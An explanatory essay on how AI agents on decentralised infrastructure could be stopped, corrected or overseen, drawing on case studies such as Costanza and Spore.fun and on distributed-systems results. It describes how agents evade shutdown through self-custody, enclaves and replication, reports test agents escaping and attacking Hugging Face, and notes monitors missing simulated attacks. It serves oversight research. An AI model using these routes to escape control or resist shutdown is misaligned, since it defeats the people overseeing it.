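# Shutdown and intervention for AI agents running on decentralised infrastructure

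## What it means to stop, correct or oversee an agent that has no single operator

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or money, with little human direction. Most agents run on servers controlled by one company, which can switch them off. Others run on decentralised infrastructure, meaning computing, storage and payment systems that are run by many independent parties and that none of them can halt alone. Developers choose this infrastructure partly so that users don't have to trust whoever launched the agent. But it also means that no single company can switch the agent off, so it is unclear who could stop it or what stopping it would involve.

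### The ordinary case

A shipping company that runs a freight-booking agent on a commercial cloud service can end the agent's process, revoke the passwords and keys it uses to reach the bank and the booking systems, rewrite its instructions, and read its logs. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of halting AI systems, explains why these powers work whatever the model produces. A language model that "sends" an email only outputs a request, which is carried out by a separate, conventional program that holds the mail account. Revoking that program's credential, closing its account or cutting its connection prevents it from carrying out the request.

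*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a standard for such agents that it calls interruptibility. Human operators must be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the means of doing so. Whoever controls the execution environment must not only halt the agent but also revert its effects where necessary. This standard presupposes a party with override power, meaning one that can decide alone to stop or change a running system. The shipping company has this power, but it can lose its powers one at a time.

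### Taking the operator's powers away

An agent may keep its funds on a blockchain, a public log of transactions that many computers maintain together. The people who run those computers, called validators, use a shared procedure to agree on which transactions enter the log and in what order. A transfer must be signed with the account's private key. If only the agent has that key (self-custody), the company behind the agent can neither move the funds nor ask a bank to freeze them. One validator may ignore the agent's payments, but others will include them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, calls this censorship resistance, meaning that a user can always get a valid transaction onto the chain in good time, even if adversaries control some of the validators. How much this protects the agent depends on what it owns.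 Circle and Tether, which issue tokens pegged to the dollar, can freeze those tokens and do so at sanctions authorities' request, but ether and bitcoin have no issuer that could freeze them.

Some of an agent's rules can be moved into a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written and can hold and send money. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) points out that nobody, including the contract's author, can modify or end it unless the author wrote that power into the code. A pause function will work if the contract has one, but adding one later requires the agreement of a supermajority of the blockchain's validators. Intervention is easier when the agent relies on a large model, because the model has to run on a physical machine outside the blockchain. Every validator repeats every computation, which makes heavy work on the chain prohibitively expensive.

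An agent can also run outside a cloud company, on a compute market where independent owners rent out processors, often for cryptocurrency. The industry calls this a "decentralised physical infrastructure network", or DePIN. An owner who shuts down a machine stops the instance of the agent running on it. If the agent has money and an automatic way of renting machines, it can start again on another owner's hardware.

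The owner of a rented machine could still look inside the agent, copy its key or edit its instructions. An enclave, a hardware-protected area of the processor, should prevent this. Enclaves also provide attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that a particular program is running in a genuine enclave. Attestation can help an overseer as well as the agent, because someone who has read the published code can confirm that the running copy contains the expected stop function. If the code is secret, attestation proves only that some program ran unaltered. The owner can still switch the agent off, even if the enclave prevents them from reading it.

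Enclaves can also be breached. Allen and colleagues note that the designs now common in servers defend against hostile software but give up resistance to physical attack. One published attack, TEE.Fail, uses a device on the memory bus and exploits the fact that identical data produce identical encrypted text. An earlier flaw, ÆPIC Leak, let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations with software alone. A manufacturer that colluded with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake enclave, although this would not necessarily give access to one already running. Someone trying to intervene might therefore get into an enclave, but has no reliable way to do so.

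### Seven things that "shutdown" can mean

Several parties now each have part of the control that the shipping company once had alone, and it matters which part an intervener wants. Suppose the agent now trades tokens. It has three copies, all with the same key, running in enclaves on machines in three countries. It owns ether and dollar tokens, posts through an account on X, and has left a standing order in a smart contract that anyone may trigger when a price is reached.

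| Operation | How it could succeed | What could go on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Halting one copy | One machine owner cuts the power | The other two copies trade |
| Halting all copies | All three owners cut the power together | Someone triggers the standing order, and it executes |
| Freezing assets | The issuer freezes the dollar tokens | The copies run and spend the ether |
| Revoking permissions | X suspends the account | Trading continues, since it never needed X |
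| Changing goals or code | The copies accept an update with new trading rules | The old standing order remains in force |
| Observing | Anyone follows the payments on the public log | The observer can prevent none of them |
| Undoing effects | A trading partner agrees to send the money back | The agent makes the same trade again tomorrow |

Correcting an agent means changing its goals or code while it keeps running. Overseeing it means observing it with the ability to stop or correct it.

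*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) shows that the gaps in the table also arise outside blockchains, in test environments that a single organisation controls. Programs an agent has launched, tasks it has scheduled and work it has delegated to other agents can all continue after it stops. Stopping the agent can also trigger a program set to act when a regular signal from the agent ceases. Lu proposes keeping protected records of everything each agent starts, using them to cancel tasks and revoke access, disabling any such trigger before the halt, and then having an independent verifier look for processes still running. These steps reach only what the evaluator controls, and they may not undo effects on other people's systems. For an agent spread over a compute market, such records are hard to keep, because the blockchain preserves its payments but nobody is responsible for listing its copies and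 subagents.

Revoking an agent's credential can affect more agents than halting it would. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out a scheme in which withdrawing one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of subagents further down the chain of delegation, so nobody has to find the subagents first. But the method requires an issuer who can withdraw the credential, and a private key that only the agent holds has no issuer.

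### Who can decisively intervene

Hu and Rong pose the general question of who can decisively intervene "when something must stop, change, or be ended". To answer it, they divide a decentralised agent and its infrastructure into six layers. The bottom layer consists of cables, data centres and wireless networks, and the next consists of the internet protocols that route traffic. The blockchain, the compute market and the enclave are the third, fourth and fifth layers. The top layer is the agent itself, with its model, memory and keys.

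At each layer they find a party that cannot do what a regulator might ask. Cable operators carry encrypted traffic they cannot read. Validators process valid transactions without judging their purpose, machine owners host work they cannot inspect, and chip makers cannot remotely access the enclaves they sold. An order to terminate the agent may go unfulfilled, in their words, "not because of defiance, but because of architectural impossibility".

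They treat this as a matter of degree, which they call infrastructural hardness: how far the underlying systems resist unilateral intervention, termination or collapse. Six properties contribute to it:

- how many machines execute the agent's work, and how widely they are spread
- whether the agent alone controls its keys and assets
- whether changing the system's parameters takes the agreement of many parties
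- whether the agent has the resources to continue without any particular provider
- whether anyone can alter the code after release
- how far earlier choices restrict later changes

Hu and Rong don't say how to weight or measure these factors, so the scale can rank little more than clear cases. Spore.fun, a platform whose agents keep their keys in enclaves, is near the hard-to-stop end. Andy Ayrey's agent Truth Terminal, which received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, is lower because its public activity depended on an account that X could suspend.

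How hard an agent is to stop does not depend on how autonomous it is. An agent on a company's cloud may work for weeks without human direction, yet the company can still shut it down in a second. A smart contract that follows three fixed rules has almost no autonomy but may be impossible for anyone to stop. If the freight agent moved from the cloud to an enclave on a compute market, it would become much harder to stop without becoming more capable. Testing a model's capabilities is therefore not enough to determine whether anyone can stop an agent built on it.

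"Architectural impossibility" is too strong, however. Hu and Rong say that an agent remains vulnerable to failures at any layer. It needs a machine, a network connection and a way to pay, all at once. It can survive a failure in one layer if that layer has substitutes, such as another machine owner, route or validator. If a layer has few substitutes, robustness in the others helps little. Their definition also concerns only *unilateral* override, so it doesn't address what many validators or machine owners could do together.

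### Unstoppable agents and where they come from

In their survey, Allen and colleagues use a starker term, "unstoppable autonomous agents", for autonomous agents that cannot be shut down and that may also have cryptocurrency wallets, social media accounts and other tools. They leave open the question of which technical and institutional mechanisms can reliably detect such agents and shut them down on decentralised infrastructure, where no single party has the authority or ability to intervene. Taken literally, the definition rules out any way of shutting these agents down, so it is best read as meaning that no single party can do it. Detection is part of the question because no one can act against copies that nobody has noticed.

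The legal authority to stop a system and the technical means to do so can also be missing separately, and Perez has some evidence of this. He had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked a party with legal authority, while cases involving physical harm or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. An agent with no operator could easily lack both, but the figures are weak evidence about decentralised agents in particular, because the coding was done by machine and the incidents cover AI systems of every kind.

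An agent can end up without a single operator because its creator deliberately released it. On Spore.fun, according to Hu and Rong, even the person who deploys an agent cannot terminate it afterwards. Supporters see this as an advantage, because if a creator can empty an agent's wallet, people can trust the agent only as far as they trust its creator.

An agent can also be abandoned without any such decision. The people behind it may lose the keys, lose interest or close their company, and the agent keeps running for as long as it can pay for its machines. Perez cites a warning by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain that agents may end up like space junk unless a framework specifies under what authority to turn them off. Someone who has lost interest in the agent or forgotten about it may still hold a working stop key.

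The remaining route is escape, in which an agent leaves the environment its operator controls. In July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. These agents had an operator throughout, unlike the agent Allen and colleagues describe, which escapes and becomes independent by replicating itself. In their survey, published that August, they still judged full replication onto outside infrastructure to be beyond current models, but they relied on tests from 2025, in which models could rent cloud machines and write self-propagating programs but struggled with identity checks. If an agent does replicate itself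 this way, it will be running where nobody has designed limits for it.

### With the agent's cooperation or without it

Regardless of how an agent lost its operator, some ways of stopping it need its cooperation and others don't. A stop order that each copy must look up works only if the copies obey it. Corrigibility also depends on cooperation, because it is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its legitimate principals (the people or bodies whose instructions it should follow). Cutting the power, freezing tokens and removing copies don't require the agent to cooperate.

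This distinction differs from the one between controls inside and outside the agent. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) separates internal kill switches, which alter the model or its instructions and need privileged access, from external ones, which act only through what the agent reads, such as text on a web page. Anyone who controls that text can use an external switch, but it works only if the agent heeds what it reads, and the paper names corrigibility as the property the switch has to induce. Someone has to build a smart-contract spending cap into the agent's wallet beforehand, but the cap then applies whatever the model outputs.

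An agent's cooperation can fail because it refuses to stop or because it obeys the wrong person. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. He concludes that stopping an agent must depend on controls it cannot alter, disable or circumvent. For the freight agent in the cloud, this advice is sound and fairly easy to follow. On decentralised infrastructure, those controls are scattered among machine owners, token issuers and validators, who would have to act together. Any measure that relies on the agent's cooperation generally has to be in place before the agent is released.

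## What keeps such an agent running: two deployed examples

How useful those scattered controls are depends on the agent. Costanza, which gives money to charity, and Spore.fun, a platform whose agents issue their own tokens and breed, are good test cases because the people behind them advertised both as beyond human control. Yet both depend heavily on outsiders who could withdraw their support.

### Costanza's daily cycle

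Andrew Russell launched Costanza in 2026 on Base, a blockchain that the exchange Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. He calls it "an autonomous AI agent that can't be turned off" in his announcement, which AInauten's *Show HN* reproduces. A smart contract holds the agent's money and rules, and a language model makes the decisions. Running the model on a blockchain would be too expensive, so the contract pays outsiders to run it once a day.

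The day begins with an auction. The contract offers a bounty for running the model, and the lowest bid wins. The winner puts up a bond, a deposit that it loses if it fails to deliver. It then runs Hermes 4 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, on protected hardware. Intel's TDX turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave, and Nvidia's confidential-computing mode extends the protection to the graphics processor, which does most of the arithmetic. The winner sends the contract the model's decision and the hardware's attestation that the expected program produced it.

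The contract first checks the attestation. If it is valid and comes from a setup registered with the contract, the contract carries out the decision and pays the winner. The model can choose only to donate, invest, adjust referral commissions or do nothing. A runner who dislikes the day's donation can choose not to send it, but can't redirect it.

This makes halting a copy almost pointless. Between runs there is no process to kill. Unplugging the runner's machine disrupts only one day's decision, because somebody else can start again from the same contract the next day. Breaking into an enclave to find the agent's private key doesn't help either, because the contract holds the money and releases it only when it receives an acceptable attestation. Someone who could forge attestations might get around this. This account follows Russell's description of the design, but Base's transaction log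 is public, so anyone can count how often the cycle has actually completed.

### The price of silencing it

The obvious attack is to win the auction and then do nothing. Winning is easy, because a saboteur who never expects to collect the bounty can bid next to nothing for it. The real cost is the bond. It starts at some amount B and rises by 10% for each consecutive day on which the winner fails to deliver, so the saboteur loses B on the first day, 1.1B on the second and 1.21B on the third. Silencing the agent for n days in a row costs

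B + 1.1B + 1.1²B + … + 1.1ⁿ⁻¹B = B(1.1ⁿ − 1)/0.1.

| Days silenced in a row | Bond lost on the last day | Total lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 7 | 1.8B | 9.5B |
| 14 | 3.5B | 28B |
| 30 | 15.9B | 164B |
| 90 | 4,830B | 53,120B |

If B were $100, a week would cost about $950, a month about $16,400 and three months more than $5 million. A year would be unaffordable at any realistic bond. A wealthy opponent could stop the agent from acting for a short time, perhaps to block one donation, but not permanently.

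The saboteur's forfeited bonds go into Costanza's treasury, which pays no bounty on days when nobody delivers. After a month without a delivery, the agent would have 164B more and could pay for more runs, so the saboteur would find it harder to exhaust its funds later.

The scheme has two weaknesses, though. The increase applies to *consecutive* missed days, so if one successful run resets the bond, a saboteur could block every other day for B each time. Blocking half of a month's decisions this way would cost 15B, whereas blocking fifteen days in a row would cost nearly 32B. The rising bond also burdens honest runners. After thirty missed days, the next winner would have to put up more than 17B and would lose it if a machine crashed at the wrong moment. Some would stay away, so the agent might remain silent even after the saboteur had left.

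### What Russell's claim leaves out

The bond puts a price on attacks by outsiders through the auction. Other people can stop Costanza without using the auction, as Russell acknowledges in saying that the agent needs a treasury and bidders.

With no income, a treasury of T dollars and an average cost of c dollars a day, the agent lasts T/c days. Earning c dollars a day is hard. In Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a developer in Poland describes giving a different agent 21.50 dollar tokens, a server and the single task of covering its own costs. After a month the wallet held 22.61, so the agent had earned $1.11. The server cost roughly $10 a day by the developer's own estimate, which means the agent had covered less than half a percent of its expenses. This is one self-reported trial, and Costanza doesn't have to earn money in the same way because people can give it money, but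 it then depends on continued gifts. An empty treasury wouldn't destroy the contract, and a new gift or a volunteer willing to run the model for free could restart the auctions.

The auction is less open than it appears, because at publication the contract accepted only one registered setup, on Google Cloud. Attestation depends on measurements of what is running on the machine, including the firmware, the low-level software that starts it up. If Google changed the firmware and nobody registered the new version, the contract would reject every honest run. Google could do this during routine maintenance, at no cost and without knowing about Costanza. An outsider would have to forfeit 164B to get the same result for a month.

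Whoever can register a new setup could bring the agent back after such a change. If that power also covers the program inside the enclave, its holder could change how the agent makes decisions, which is a larger power than turning it off. If nobody can register a new setup, the agent is harder to interfere with, but a firmware update could end it for good and leave its money stuck in the contract.

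Costanza isn't alone in relying on a few large companies. Users of EigenCompute, another service for running programs in TDX enclaves, have to trust Intel for the hardware, Google for the attestation service and EigenLabs as the sole operator of the key management system, according to EigenCloud's *Security and Trust Model*. EigenCompute's developers are working on dividing the keys among several parties. Costanza doesn't need a key manager for its treasury, but it does depend on Intel, Google and Coinbase. Coinbase has run the machine that orders Base's transactions and could therefore delay bids and results, although users can submit transactions through Ethereum instead. The model, Hermes 4, is the only component that nobody can withdraw, because copies are already in circulation.

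Russell's claim is therefore true in the narrow sense that nobody can simply order Costanza to stop and expect it to happen. The agent may still stop running, probably because of an unregistered update or a lack of donors. AInauten worries more about imitators. Costanza is fairly harmless because its rules allow it few actions, and somebody who reused the design could change those rules.

### Spore.fun

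Costanza is a single contract with a new runner each day. Spore.fun's agents keep their keys and memories inside enclaves, pay their own rent and produce offspring. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a compute market whose machines have enclaves, opened Spore.fun to the public on 25 December 2024. In his launch post, Tong set the rule that "AI must be created only by AI".

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, observed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts on X by the first agent, all but 946 of them replies, traced the agents' token launches and payments on the Solana blockchain, and held two hour-long interviews with core developers. The public record is good evidence of what the agents posted and paid, but the study's account of what happened behind the scenes relies heavily on people who had built the system and wanted it to succeed.

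Each agent starts by issuing a memecoin, a token that people buy mainly to speculate, and promotes it on X. Its treasury pays for its enclave. If the token's total valuation reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce by copying its settings, randomly changing some of them (such as how often it posts), and starting a child agent with its own wallet and token. An agent that does not reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, must destroy itself, and any remaining money goes into a common treasury. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of a parent's tokens voted on the characteristics and purpose of its children.

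The agents bred as designed. The first had two children, Adam and Eve, followed by generations of six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 all thirteen descendants had stopped running. The original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet and a token valued at $1.1 million.

No regulator or court had stopped them. Traders had a lot to do with it, especially "snipers", people and bots that watched the public wallets used to pay for new launches. When a parent issued a child's token, snipers bought up the initial supply in the same block of transactions, which left little for other buyers and drained the child's funds. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out Generation 1, presumably meaning the first attempts at offspring, since the original agent outlived all the others. The market for memecoins also cooled. An agent that has to sell a popular token to pay its rent is easy to kill, even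 unintentionally. But this pressure removes unpopular agents, and there is no reason to expect those to be the harmful ones.

### What humans still controlled

The developers hurriedly wrote a patch that spread each launch over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had traded least. Ordinary buyers complained, so a later version created candidates one at a time, abandoned any with suspicious early trading and published a token's address only when the buying looked genuine. Parent agents launch their children's tokens, so the developers were changing agents already in operation, unless each patch applied only to new agents. Hu and Rong wonder whether evolution that needs this much help counts as happening "in the wild". The patches are encouraging for anyone who wants to stop or correct an agent, because they show that its makers could still change the system after launch.

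The developers could apparently also terminate any agent at will, since Hu and Rong report that they had a kill switch. Unless the system changed in between, this contradicts Hu and Rong's claim a year later in *Sovereign Agents* that deployers can't do this. The earlier case study seems the better evidence because it draws on interviews with the developers, whereas the later paper uses Spore.fun only as a brief illustration of its theory. Some doubt remains, because the case study also uses "killswitch" for the programmed death of agents that fail. A kill switch is technically possible inside an enclave, because the enclave shuts out the machine's owner but doesn't remove a stop function that the developers put in the program.

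X also had power over the agents. It limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day, which barely constrained an agent that averaged about 140. More important, X requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its developer tools, and in April 2025 it adopted a policy that lets it suspend or throttle accounts it considers inauthentic. Suspension would leave the enclave running but cut the agent off from the audience that buys its token, and the rent depends on the token.

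Even strangers could change an agent's behaviour without a key, a password or permission, because the agents stored every reply and mention and drew on them in later posts. Trolls found that if they repeated an insult often enough, an agent would start repeating it too. But this wasn't a dependable way to correct an agent, because anyone else could undo the correction in the same way.

Memory also made the agents less predictable to their makers. Adam and Eve had identical code, but when a developer proposed adding "community DNA" to their offspring, Adam posted that he wanted "no human-interaction features" in his line, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong call this emergent self-determination. That is a strong conclusion to draw from what two agents said on one occasion, especially since language models can give different answers to the same question. It was also Tong who turned their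 posts into policy, writing a memo that gave Adam's descendants a harsh market regime without protection from snipers and Eve's a gentler one with room for human proposals. The episode shows that two copies of the same program can respond differently to the same proposal, so testing one copy doesn't establish how another will react.

### Truth Terminal and Freysa

Two better-known agents were independent in fewer respects. Truth Terminal began as performance art on X. *Spore in the Wild* says the agent issued its own memecoin, $GOAT, which peaked at a valuation of $1 billion, but Hu and Rong say in *Sovereign Agents* that supporters launched it. The correction matters because an agent that depends on gifts can't necessarily replace them when they stop. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) repeats reports that the agent's holdings of $GOAT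 made it a millionaire. That much money could have paid for computing for a long time, but it couldn't have restored a suspended account.

The agent Freysa controlled only a prize pool, in a game whose rules its designers had written. Players tried to persuade it to release the money, and its decisions on the transfer were binding. According to Hu and Rong, people could override those decisions only by winning the argument. This is an odd sort of override, because it works for whoever argues best, whether or not they have any right to the money.

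### Which losses pause an agent and which end it

Whether an agent survives the loss of something it needs depends largely on where its money and memory are. Costanza's money and rules are on the blockchain, so the agent can usually resume once what it lost is restored. A Spore.fun agent has its key and memory in an enclave. If the machine disappears and no recoverable copy exists elsewhere, the agent is lost and nobody can spend what is left in its wallet. The table shows the effect of losing each dependency, assuming the loss lasts long enough to matter.

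| Agent | What it needs | Who controls it | If it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costanza | Money for bounties | Donors and the markets it invests in | Pauses until someone gives more or runs the model free |
| Costanza | A runner who delivers | Bidders with the right hardware and a bond | Pauses; a saboteur pays more each day |
| Costanza | The registered cloud setup | Google, plus anyone able to register another | Pauses if someone registers a replacement, otherwise ends |
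| Costanza | Valid attestations | Intel and Nvidia | Pauses if the contract can accept other hardware, otherwise ends |
| Costanza | The Base blockchain | Coinbase and the other operators of the network | Pauses during an outage, ends if Base closes |
| Spore.fun | Demand for its token | Traders | Ends a young agent at its deadline; an older one lasts until it can't pay rent |
| Spore.fun | Machines with enclaves | Owners on Phala Network | Pauses if its key and memory are recoverable, otherwise ends |
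| Spore.fun | An account on X | X | Keeps running, but loses its audience and probably its income |
| Spore.fun | The Solana blockchain | Solana's validators | Pauses payments and launches, ends the token economy if Solana closes |
| Spore.fun | Developers who leave the kill switch alone | The Spore.fun team | Ends, if the case study is right |
| Truth Terminal | An account on X | X | Pauses its public activity; its funds remain |
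| Freysa | Money in the prize pool | Players and the agent itself | Ends the game once the agent pays out, unless someone refills the pool |

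## Getting a stop order to every running copy

Suppose the token-trading agent has three copies in three countries, and each would shut down as soon as it read a valid order. Someone still has to find the copies, deliver the order, prove that it is genuine, and confirm that all the copies have stopped. A company that owns the machines can skip some of this work. Without such an owner, each task is harder, and confirmation may be impossible.

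### When one company owns the machines

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one before letting them resume. Because OpenAI controlled the machines, it didn't need to send the agents a message or wait for a reply.

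OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting suspicious activity. In the most serious cases, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Up to an hour could therefore pass between detection and the decision to stop, though the stop itself takes very little time. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that it was building automated shutdown, but that people run the process for now.

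Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Simpler stop buttons are less dependable. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents and found that all six let some actions through after a pause, cancellation or timeout.

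Noticing the problem is hard even for an owner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI conceding that early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The article also reports that when Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring caught only eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed half of them in all ten. But an owner that knows which workload to stop can stop it.

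### Finding the copies and proving the order

Nobody controls a whole compute market. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot says that to stop a worm that uses AI to spread, defenders would have to interrupt all its copies simultaneously, "device by device by device". In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says of AI in general, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

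Stopping every copy is easier if the agent is obedient, because its copies can look for the order themselves. An overseer could publish the order at a fixed place on a blockchain, and each copy could check there before acting. The overseer then wouldn't need a list of copies to reach them. The blockchain's censorship resistance would protect the stop order as it does the agent's payments, since no single validator can keep the order off the chain. An agent built like Costanza would be easier still to stop, because all its decisions pass through one contract, and a pause function there would cover every run.

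The trading agent's copies have to fetch the order, however, and the owner of a rented machine controls its network connection. The owner can't read what is in the enclave but can hold back new blocks, so the copy gets an old state of the blockchain that doesn't include the stop order. The copy would then keep trading because it hadn't received the order. This method also doesn't reach unauthorised copies that someone has altered so that they never check for the order.

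Proving that the order is genuine is the easiest of the four tasks. Before release, the developers give every copy a public key, and the copy accepts only orders signed with the matching private key. This would have kept the agent in Perez's case from shutting down for a stranger who used someone else's display name. The signed order should also name the agent and carry a serial number that increases with each order, so that copies can reject old orders. Without the number, somebody could save a genuine "resume" order from last month and send it again after today's stop.

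### Why sending "stop" is not enough

Computer scientists explain the limits of unreliable messaging with a story about two generals. Their armies are camped on either side of an enemy valley and will win only if they attack together. The generals can communicate only by messengers, who cross the valley and may be captured. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but won't risk it until he knows the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation, but then he needs to know that it arrived, and so on.

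Sending more messages doesn't help, because no finite exchange over an unreliable link can give both generals certainty. Suppose some finite exchange could guarantee a joint attack, and take the shortest one that does. The sender of its last message never learns whether it arrived, so he must attack whether or not it did. The other general must then also attack in both cases, or the two could fail to act together. The last message therefore made no difference, and a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

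Despite this result, a copy can stop when it receives the order, without knowing whether the overseer knows it has stopped. If the link works now and then, an overseer who keeps sending the order will eventually get through and probably get a reply. The result matters when someone must act only if the others have stopped. For example, the overseer may want to start a corrected version of the trading agent with the same wallet. If the old version is still trading, the two could spend the same money on conflicting plans, and the overseer can't set a time by which starting the corrected version will be safe.

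Suppose two copies reply "stopped" and the third is silent. Its machine may have crashed, it may have stopped but its reply got lost, or it may never have received the order and still be trading. If messages can take any length of time to arrive, the overseer can't distinguish a dead machine from a slow one, so declaring the copy dead after ten minutes may be sensible but is still a guess.

An acknowledgement can also come from a server that passes on the stop order but doesn't enforce it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a test on a network of 16 servers, in which eight gateways checked an agent's permission before letting it use files or a database. Two relay servers each passed revocations on to four of the gateways. The researchers cut the link between one relay and its gateways, then withdrew the agent's permission. The relay acknowledged and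 stored the revocation, but its four gateways never received it and allowed all 112 of the calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total.

The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and on a second set of machines. The 50% figure doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in practice, because the researchers decided beforehand which calls went to which gateway. In a separate test, an agent could choose its next action after each result. When the revocation had reached every gateway, the gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the researchers blocked the last step, the agent made 344 more calls, which led to 145 changes to files and databases.

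Liu and colleagues also prove that a monitor can't do better if its only evidence is that relays have received and stored the order. Those records look the same whether or not the gateways carried out the order. The monitor would need evidence from the gateways and from the files and databases behind them. No message can get through to a gateway that is permanently cut off.

### Confirming that everything has stopped

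Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a method in 1980 for detecting when a computation spread over many machines has finished. The computation starts at one machine, the root, and spreads as machines send each other work. Each machine must eventually acknowledge every message it receives. It acknowledges most messages at once, but it waits to acknowledge the message that first put it to work until it is idle and has received acknowledgements for every message it sent.

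Suppose copy A of the trading agent gives work to B and C, and B passes some to D. D replies to B when it is idle. B replies to A only when it is idle and has D's reply, and C replies to A when it has finished. Once A has both replies and nothing left to do, the computation is over. Nobody needs a list of all the copies, because each copy keeps track of the ones it gave work to.

The method works only if every copy reports its state accurately and records each new copy it starts. If B reports that it is idle while it or D is still trading, A will wrongly conclude that everything has stopped. A will make the same mistake if D starts a copy E without recording it, because nobody is waiting for E's reply. If B's machine crashes before B replies, A will wait forever. These problems can occur even when the agent is obedient, since a faulty program can misreport its state and a machine's owner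 can restart an old snapshot that the other copies don't know about.

Even an accurate report that every copy is idle may not be enough, because scheduled tasks and the trading agent's standing order can still take effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) adds stored credentials and half-completed bookings to the list. Reports can also miss a message between providers, because the sender can truthfully report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends the message, and the recipient can truthfully report an empty inbox just before the message arrives.

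The proposed remedy requires each service to refuse new actions under the old permission, account for what it accepted earlier, and match every message sent to one received or rejected. The checker then returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". A missing report never counts as a success, even after a timeout. The protocol gave the expected answer in all 17 of the paper's tests, but none involved outside providers. On a compute market, many machine owners would probably supply no usable evidence, so the checker would often have to return "indeterminate".

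The public blockchain gives an overseer some evidence of whether an agent has stopped. If the agent's wallet makes no payments for a week, the agent has stopped paying from that wallet, but it may still be posting on X or preparing its next trade. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* similarly warns businesses against assuming that a problem is over because a dashboard is quiet, when connected services may still be carrying out earlier instructions.

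### Permission that lapses

An overseer can avoid much of this by making the agent's permission to act temporary. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for computers that kept local copies of files from a shared server. A lease gave a computer the right to use its copy for a fixed time. If the server couldn't reach the computer, it waited for the lease to run out before changing the file.

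Under a lease, services deal with an agent only until a set time unless the overseer renews its permission. The overseer can therefore stop the agent by not renewing, without sending an order to every copy, and even copies that nobody has found lose their permission. Permissions in Liu and colleagues' model also expire, so even a gateway that never receives a revocation should eventually refuse the agent. With leases, services have to check that the renewal is genuine, rather than the stop order. An attacker would have to forge a renewal to keep the agent running, but could stop it just by blocking the real ones.

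*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies the idea to agents that launch other agents. The parent signs a timestamped message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds. A subagent must include a recent heartbeat whenever it identifies itself to a service, which checks the timestamp against its own clock without contacting a central authority. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, a subagent keeps its access for at most about 40 seconds after the parent stops, compared with 15 to 60 minutes for common web credentials. In Deochake's tests, 49 agents arranged in four levels lost access within the predicted time.

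But the scheme depends on keeping the parent's signing key secret. Anyone who steals the key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and stopping the thief means telling every service to reject the key, which brings back the delivery problem. Deochake recommends storing the key in an enclave. This makes theft harder, but TEE.Fail showed that it is still possible.

### How long the agent can overrun

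The delay between a decision to stop and the last permitted action has a calculable limit. Suppose the overseer publishes the decision on a blockchain, and a renewal service refuses to renew leases once the record is final, meaning that validators can no longer practically reverse it. Let finality take F minutes, a lease last L minutes, and the clocks of the renewal service and the services dealing with the agent differ by at most e minutes. In the worst case, a copy renews just before finality and has the full lease ahead of it. The service checking the lease may also have a slow clock, so

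longest overrun = F + L + e.

Suppose a lease lasts one hour and finality takes 13 minutes, roughly what Ethereum has needed. If the overseer publishes the decision at noon, it becomes final at 12:13. A copy that renewed its lease just before then can keep running until 13:13, 73 minutes after the decision was published, plus any clock error. This doesn't include the time it takes to notice the problem and agree on the order.

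Refusing renewals as soon as the decision appears in a block would save most of the 13 minutes. If the validators then reversed that block, the agent would have stopped unnecessarily but could start again. A mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken payment, so waiting for finality seems too cautious here.

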